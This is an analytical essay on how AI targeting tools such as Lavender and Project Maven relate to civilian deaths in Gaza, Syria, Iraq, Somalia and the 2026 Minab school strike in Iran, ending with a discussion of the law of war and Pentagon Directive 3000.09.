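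The IDF calls reports that its software selects targets on its own "completely false". Its procedures require an analyst to check the basis of every suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. The officers, however, were describing practice rather than these rules. Elliott suggests that the army designed Lavender to assist analysts, who then treated it as confirmation during the rush of the first weeks. That explanation resolves most of the conflict between the two accounts, but the officers also said that the army had permitted this shortcut, which the IDF says its regulations never allow.

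Israel said that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, which would give each lawyer around 17 minutes per target, and he considers that too little for diligent review. A former US military lawyer replied that not every file needs a lawyer, and that journalism based on unnamed sources should be treated with extreme caution. The first 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so this pace shows haste in general but is weak evidence about Lavender.

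The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that tracking of everyone on them began a few weeks in, when ground troops entered Gaza. These dates are hard to reconcile. Kahn and colleagues doubt that reviews lasted only seconds. It seems likely that some officers did approve strikes this way for a time, but nobody has established how many.

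### Deaths that the rules allowed

Even perfect identification would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to attack junior militants at home because they were easiest to find there. They said it usually attacked at night, with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house. B. said the permitted number of civilian deaths per junior target was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. For strikes on some senior commanders, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths.

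Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each containing a man marked by Lavender and ten civilians, a number one officer used as an illustration. Everyone inside is killed, and Lavender marked 90 of the men correctly. The ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians, including the wrongly marked men, and the other 90 strikes kill 900. If Lavender had made no errors, civilian deaths would have fallen from 1,010 to 1,000. If the limit had been five civilians per strike, none of the strikes would have gone ahead.

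The best-supported claim about Gaza is that Israel loosened its rules of engagement. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to The Forward, the army confirmed to the Times that the rules had changed and maintained that its strikes remained lawful. +972 Magazine quotes an American general who said that in the war against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

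David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. He warned against jumping to conclusions, since Israel had given no independent access to its systems.

But the rules and the software are not really separate causes. In earlier wars, officers built a case against each man they wanted to attack at home. They could do this because there were only a few dozen such men, all senior. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank, and it could not have identified tens of thousands of people by hand. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his house. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system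 in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

Some cases fall between error and policy. B. said that Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. These results came from the definition and threshold that people had chosen, not from a malfunction. A more accurate program with the same instructions would have flagged more of these workers.

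Other failures concerned where the target was and how many civilians were present, not who was on the list. Officers told +972 that they sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked in real time, and that software miscounted the people inside. The Washington Post's sources said the army estimated the number of civilians in an area partly from phones connecting to cell towers, a method that misses anyone without a working phone.

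Outside analysts still disagree about how to interpret this record. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Beyond The Headlines*, a legal commentary on the early reports about the Gospel, argues that talk of a factory for "mass assassinations" partly reflects a misunderstanding of how armies work.

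### A vehicle in Barisha

Reports on American cases give fewer details about the software but more about the people it may have harmed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, describes a case from October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha.

About 300 metres from the compound, two men were driving their friend Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men's vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

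The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi connects the survivor's account with the book's separate account by time and place, so the link between Maven and these deaths is plausible but not confirmed.

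If the link to Maven is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then decided that the vehicle was a threat. The detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, and a better detector would also have found the men. Yet the software may well have changed the outcome, since the soldiers might never have noticed the men without it. Few known cases connect AI to a civilian death so directly.

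### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. The US military has admitted the death but not the role of AI.

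That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that "we've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) pairs her statement with the admission that a strike killed a civilian. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a late-2024 report said the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and a July 2025 report confirmed one, an adult man. His family received a condolence letter, dated January 2025, that did not explain how he had died.

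Airwars then asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it at any point in the targeting, and later that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both answers could be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used, which seems likely. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target.

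The al-Rawi case is strong evidence that a US strike killed a civilian, but it is only weak evidence that AI made a mistake. Image recognition may have identified the car correctly, and al-Rawi may have been a bystander whom nobody saw, or image recognition may have played no part in selecting the car. The military would have to publish the target file to settle this, and the file may not record which tools its staff used.

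### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether civilian harm became more or less common after AI arrived. Shabibi therefore looked at Somalia, where the US had attacked the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade and where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures for alleged US strikes:

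| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

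The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine out of 64 to at least 31 out of 153, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, and it fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

But earlier in 2017, President Trump had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without Maven. The Intercept acknowledges them, and says that drawing significant conclusions about the role of AI is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses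 which strikes used it.

The looser rules began several months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes those months. A better test would compare only those months with the ones after December 2017, because the rules would be more similar. However, it would include so few strikes that it could detect only a large effect.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The November analysis has at least 104 deaths in four years alone, more than the low end of that range, probably because the analysis includes strikes with a weaker link to US forces. The Intercept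 (2019) described a possible source of undercounting, US assessments that dismissed reports of civilian deaths on doubtful grounds.

Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures don't establish how accurate the models were in Somalia, where the terrain was most familiar because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The military also worried less about failure in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

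### What a fair comparison would need

Measuring the effect of AI on civilian deaths would require comparing strikes made with and without it, against similar targets and under the same rules. None of these wars allows that comparison. Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, so none of the three can serve as a comparison for the others. In Gaza, the rules changed on the first day, the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists two weeks later, and ground troops went in soon after, so the effects of these changes can't be separated using the monthly death toll.

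Publishing which strikes used AI would help, and it seems feasible. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, according to Airwars, so the military could copy that notice into the record of each strike. But a simple comparison of strikes with and without AI could still mislead. AI-assisted strikes would look worse than they should if officers used AI mainly when they were in a hurry, because haste also causes errors, and better than they should if officers used it mainly against isolated military bases.

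Death counts also don't distinguish between mistaken targets, accepted risks to bystanders and missiles that missed. Investigators would have to establish the cause for each strike.

US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia this year, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

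### The case that AI reduces harm

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That fairly summarizes the public record, but the Somalia figures could not have shown a modest benefit. If Maven had prevented one in five civilian deaths, looser rules could easily have caused enough additional deaths to hide the effect.

The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its AI tools had, "if anything", "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It made a similar claim about the Gospel early in the war, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). It has not published error rates with and without the software. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures.

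B. told +972 that he had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Lavender should be compared with the officers who would otherwise have chosen the targets that October. Many of them were grieving and angry, and they might have made more mistakes, but nobody has published their error rate. Even if Lavender was more accurate, it could have led to more deaths, because the officers could not have chosen nearly as many targets by hand.

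Supporters also argue that AI shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. After 14 months of war, Palestinian health authorities had counted more than 45,000 dead in Gaza. The death toll and the length of the war give his argument little support, but they don't refute it, because the war might have lasted even longer without AI.

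*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, makes the most specific proposals. It suggests software that compares the images behind a damage estimate with newer ones and points out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Palantir has demonstrated a program that looks for civilians in and around proposed targets. These uses are technically plausible, but the evidence for them comes from proposals and demonstrations, not from use in war.

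Armies might also use such checks mainly to save time. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Software that gave this assurance faster would allow more strikes, but it would protect civilians only if its assurance were as reliable as the slow process it replaced. According to a review of Manson's book in Inside Story, Maven's founders mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and do not seem to have given civilian casualties much attention.

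CNA also proposes software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the attackers to passers-by they may miss while concentrating on the target. At Barisha, Maven reportedly alerted US forces to a vehicle they had missed, and the commander treated the vehicle as a target.

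## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. American records still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Outsiders can follow this error through most of the American targeting process. The account of the building's history comes from public evidence, but most information about the decision to strike it comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

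### Two missiles on a school day

The strike took place on a Saturday, when Iranian schools are open. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and state media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children, but many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher quoted by Airwars (2026) said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit. An earlier official estimate, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March, put the strike at 10:45, but this is probably wrong, since one mother got the school's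 call at 11:08.

The physical evidence leaves little doubt that the missiles were American. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Bellingcat, a group that analyses online evidence, located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base while smoke was already rising near the school. President Trump has blamed Iran and said this summer, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, but he did not accept responsibility.

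The missiles apparently hit where officers had aimed them, so a guidance failure is an unlikely explanation. Two missiles hit the school, and others hit at least six buildings in the base next door. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Centcom officers had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

### Why the death toll changed

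The latest assessment by Airwars, from 8 October, puts the number of dead at between 157 and 168, including at least 123 children, none older than 13. Between 95 and 111 people were injured. Earlier figures ranged widely:

| When | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iranian state broadcaster | 40 |
| 1 March | Iranian education ministry | 149 students |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168 |
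| March | US press | at least 175 |
| 9 April | Minab's prosecutor | 156 |
| 8 October | Airwars | 157–168 |

The reported death toll rose at first as rescuers dug through the rubble. Some later counts were probably too high, because the state of the remains made it easy to count one person twice. An Iranian official said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 after what he called detailed investigations, and his total includes a six-month-old fetus.

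Airwars adds a name from a government list to its minimum count only after it finds an independent source. The minimum therefore stood at 152 for a time, then rose to 157 as more testimony appeared, and Airwars has names for all 157.

The old figure of 168 persists partly because it became a political symbol. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and the country's negotiators named their team "Minab 168". The common description of the building as a girls' school is also misleading, because boys used the ground floor and girls the upper one. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

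### A school on an old base

The school building once belonged to an IRGC naval base. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that it had been "fenced off" sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show a separate entrance, coloured walls by 2018 and, in the months before the strike, playground markings. Reuters found the school's website, which had photos of pupils in pink and white, and its entry in a local business listing. Three days after the strike, Al Jazeera published an analysis showing that the school had been separate from the military site for at least ten years.

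The school was still close to the base, and Associated Press places both within the same walled compound. The agency also says that more than 30 schools with this name serve families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority. Children are civilians whatever their parents do, so these ties did not make the school a military target. Nothing published suggests that software singled out the pupils' community, or that their families' links to the Guard affected the decision. The building seems to have been on the target list because of its former use.

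### The note from 2019

At least one American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

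An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago but that the people who developed targets did not know about it. Both reports may rest on the same few officials, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The military plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the switch is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Problems had also appeared before Minab. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

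When databases aren't linked, one can list a building as a school while another lists it as a naval facility, and the contradiction can last for years because nobody sees both records. An analyst's good work may change nothing unless somebody copies the finding into the database that target developers read.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. The age of the pictures has become a standard part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because images from early 2019 should already have shown the wall and the painted surfaces that Reuters traced back to 2018. A newer picture would have given reviewers another chance to notice the error, and the playground markings might have helped. But reviewers could probably have found it in the old pictures by looking for signs of civilian use, as the analyst apparently did that year.

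### The checks before the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Centcom usually reviews targets. Centcom maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers recheck the targets. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel for changes.

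In that procedure, the software looks for a change only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer who reads "IRGC naval facility" in the record and sees a walled building beside a base has little reason to request a comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

A lawyer working from the same entry would have had the same problem, so their errors would have been correlated. The lawyer can decide whether an attack on a naval facility is lawful, but that decision does not correct an entry that wrongly identifies the building as one.

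Other checks could have used different information. Target vetting, an optional step, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

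A no-strike list is supposed to protect schools even when a target file is wrong. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told Associated Press that the lists were well known to be out of date and that staff cuts stopped the centre's work on updating them. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

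The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the most damaging allegation, which officials made to CNN. They said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for reasons of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. This can be true even if nobody in the targeting process knew about the school, because commanders may have known that many records were old without knowing which ones were wrong. If so, they had a reason to check the whole list, and the missing 2019 note explains less of why the strike happened. But the claim relies on unnamed officials, and the warnings are not public.

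### What Maven added

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry, based on people involved in it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures described in that account as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day of the war. They also said that some Centcom staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets now took minutes, rather than the hours it took in earlier conflicts.

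This is the strongest public evidence that AI contributed to the strike, but "recommended" could mean two things. Maven may have displayed a site that planners had put on a list years earlier, perhaps with a rank and a suggested weapon. Or it may have searched the database for IRGC facilities and proposed the building as a new target. In the first case, the strike would probably have gone ahead without Maven. In the second, a slower search by people might have left the building out or given someone time to question it.

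Albergotti favours the first version. His sources thought the compound was probably a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But they were describing usual practice and did not claim to have seen the file. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know, and their account is six months newer.

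Speed also plays a different role in the two versions. Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. If the site had been on a list for ten years, the military had plenty of time to validate it and didn't. Even so, speed could have mattered in the last days before the war, when staff had to refresh a list long enough for more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. Knowing how long anyone spent on the Minab file, and what the screen showed about the age of the data, would help settle this.

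### People, process or software

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists. He adds that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The record became wrong when the building stopped being part of the base, between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon founded Project Maven only in 2017, so no AI system in Maven could have caused the original error.

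Software that the military could have used might plausibly have caught the error, because current software can easily compare a target's label with a map or a business listing. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the software that Centcom did use took the label from the database and passed the site on. Albergotti's article also calls the initial speculation about AI wrong. It was too early to say that in March, and the claim looks less secure now.

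Crootof wrote in April that bad data had probably led to the strike, but she blamed the Pentagon's decision-making process. In her view, whether that process would catch mistakes matters more than whether it included AI. She points to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians. In both, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that they had the right target. She argues that AI can make such errors more frequent because it produces bad results faster and makes people more confident in them.

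Her explanation fits the later evidence best, partly because it is broad enough to include nearly all of it. Unlinked databases, skipped checks and misplaced trust in Maven are all process failures. But the explanation is too broad to show whether an army trying to prevent a similar strike should spend first on the databases, on more reviewers or on retraining the people who use Maven.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials take a similar view of the war as a whole. They say that AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. That could describe Minab, but none of these officials was speaking about the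 school.

Most of the unnamed sources have an interest in who gets blamed. Intelligence analysts look better if commanders ignored their warnings, and Centcom officers look better if the DIA supplied bad data. People close to the AI programmes benefit if humans are at fault. Any of them may still be right, but their interests are a reason to prefer claims that several rival groups accept. All the groups seem to accept that the record was out of date, but not all of them seem to accept that staff trusted Maven too much.

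David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No account of the strike contradicts this. But this does little to explain the cause, because the person could have spent anywhere from a few seconds to an hour on the file.

### Did a language model invent the target?

No published evidence suggests a hallucination, such as a language model reporting a barracks where the database listed none. In Minab the database already listed a military facility, so a model that summarised the entry accurately would have repeated the error.

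Claude was the language model in Maven at the time, and accounts of its role differ too. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. The source may have wanted to defend the company, but Albergotti also describes Claude as a tool for scanning and summarising documents.

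An accurate summary can still mislead by leaving something out. If the entry for Minab said "IRGC facility, last reviewed 2019" and a model shortened it to "IRGC facility", the reader would lose the review date, the one detail that might have prompted a check. There is no evidence that this happened, but investigators could test it if the military kept the model's inputs and answers for the Minab file. A language model could also have helped catch the error, since with a search tool it might well have found the school's website.

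According to Futurism, The New York Times reported in March that the military was investigating whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the strike. Officials told the newspaper that the strike was ultimately "human error" whatever the investigation found. Because their conclusion did not depend on the findings, it is a statement about responsibility and not evidence about whether software contributed.

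### The UN finding

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children. According to EconoTimes, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike amounted to the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Intent is another obstacle. Crootof writes that nobody is or should be criminally liable for an act in war unless someone acted wilfully. An officer who sincerely thought the building was a naval facility did not mean to attack a school, so a prosecutor would have to establish what particular officers knew. The reported warnings about old intelligence would matter a great deal, because an officer who ignored them would find it harder to plead an honest mistake.

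The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target doesn't depend on proving that anyone meant to hit civilians. The school's website and business listing suggest that better verification was feasible, at least for a fixed building that planners had years to study.

### The unpublished inquiry

In March, Centcom commissioned an independent investigation by a general outside the command, who submitted findings in April. Centcom was still reviewing them in the summer. An official told CNN that the causes of the targeting error needed more examination because the mistakes went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon publish the findings.

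Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has released the report since. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

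Secrecy inside the military may have done more immediate harm. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that within a week analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the available intelligence. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president and the agency's director lost his job.

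Centcom also let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the information. If other database entries had the same fault, the people best placed to find them may not have known what to look for.

### What has changed since

By September, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

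These changes address the Minab error quite directly. Software can compare every target with public maps and listings, even when no reviewer is suspicious, and those sources contain evidence that the target database lacks. The school would have been easy to detect because it had a website, a business listing and painted walls. A village school with no website, or a house that displaced families had moved into a week earlier, would be much harder to detect.

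Nobody has published how often the new checks find an error or raise a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose a list of 1,000 sites includes ten that are now civilian. If the software flags eight of them and 5% of the other 990, analysts get about 58 flags, roughly one in seven of them correct. Reviewing those would be manageable and well worth doing. But analysts who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags quickly. They may also treat the two unflagged civilian sites as safer to strike than before, and the reported overconfidence in Maven could then continue in a new form.

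Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who resolves an inconsistency on the screen has not necessarily changed the database entry, so the same false label can appear in the next list or reach a planner who works without Maven. The reported changes don't link the target database to the tool that held the 2019 note or speed up the replacement of MIDB. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope more AI and better connections will reduce errors, but those connections have been delayed for years.

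New software also cannot supply enough experienced people to act on what it flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

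## What rules and technical checks add to human review

Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and verification is also a legal duty. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### What a reviewer must do by law

The Protocol requires attackers to limit attacks to military objectives (the duty of distinction) and to do everything feasible to verify a target. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is one. The same presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. People who plan or decide on an attack must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, refrain if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and cancel it if the target turns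 out not to be military.

In the invented city, where 48% of the adults on the list were combatants, the presumption should protect everyone on it until someone finds more evidence. But it helps only when a reviewer has doubts. The Minab entry reportedly listed a naval facility, so an officer who read only that entry would have had no doubt to resolve in the school's favour. The duty to verify matters more here, because it obliges the officer to look for reasons to doubt. Software can also keep a reviewer from having doubts they should have, for instance by leaving out the date of an old report.

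The duty to verify clearly covers the commander who approves a strike, and probably the officers who prepare the file. It is less clear whether it covers an analyst who accepts the label "truck" or an engineer who set a threshold years earlier.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Most of its rules on attacks bind them anyway as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory. The presumption is the most disputed of these rules. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. Under a 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military.

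The word "feasible" is also open to interpretation. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the word means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. It added that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

### Why the law contains no error rate

None of these rules specifies how sure an attacker must be. They apply to each decision separately, based on the information reasonably available at the time, and not to the overall error rate. An officer who strikes a house despite good reason to think it is civilian breaks the law even if 99% of the army's other targets are military, while one who hits a school after checking everything may not have broken it.

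Choosing a number would also be hard. A 1% limit on the share of civilians marked would have allowed the invented city's list, even though half of it was wrong. The sensible level of certainty also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A 5% chance that a remote radar is a weather station is easier to accept than a 5% chance that a barracks is a school. A military could also treat a legal limit as an allowance. With a limit of 5%, it could strike 13,000 sites, hit 650 civilian ones, and still claim to have complied.

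Because the law sets no numerical limit on error, nobody can test a targeting system and certify that it meets the legal standard. Armed forces could set error limits in their own policies, separately for each type of target, without a change in the law.

### Directive 3000.09

The most-cited Pentagon policy on this subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Department of Defense summary adds that users must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, and that weapons must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

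The directive doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate, and it sets no minimum time per target, list of evidence that an operator must see, or number of reviewers. The US government has told other states that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that judgment can mean deciding how, when and where to use a weapon instead of approving each target. So the directive does not forbid weapons that select their own targets, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. The directive is looser than Defense One's description of Pentagon policy as requiring humans to select all targets.

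The directive distinguishes weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, weapons that select targets while an operator watches and can stop them, and weapons that need no further human action once activated. "Human in the loop" usually refers to the first kind. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating these definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

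The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* probably does not cover decision-support systems. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and Maven seems to fit that exclusion because it recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The directive could arguably still apply, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out or ranks targets for its operator, and Maven's users can select a target, pick a missile and order the strike in one program. But the missile and the software are separate products, and the Pentagon has little reason to read its own rule broadly.

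If the directive does not cover Maven, it would require realistic testing of a missile that finds its own target, but not of software that proposes 1,000 targets for ordinary missiles. A wrong recommendation from the software can kill as many people as an error by the missile.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes the concern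 that a badly tested weapon could also hit American and allied troops.

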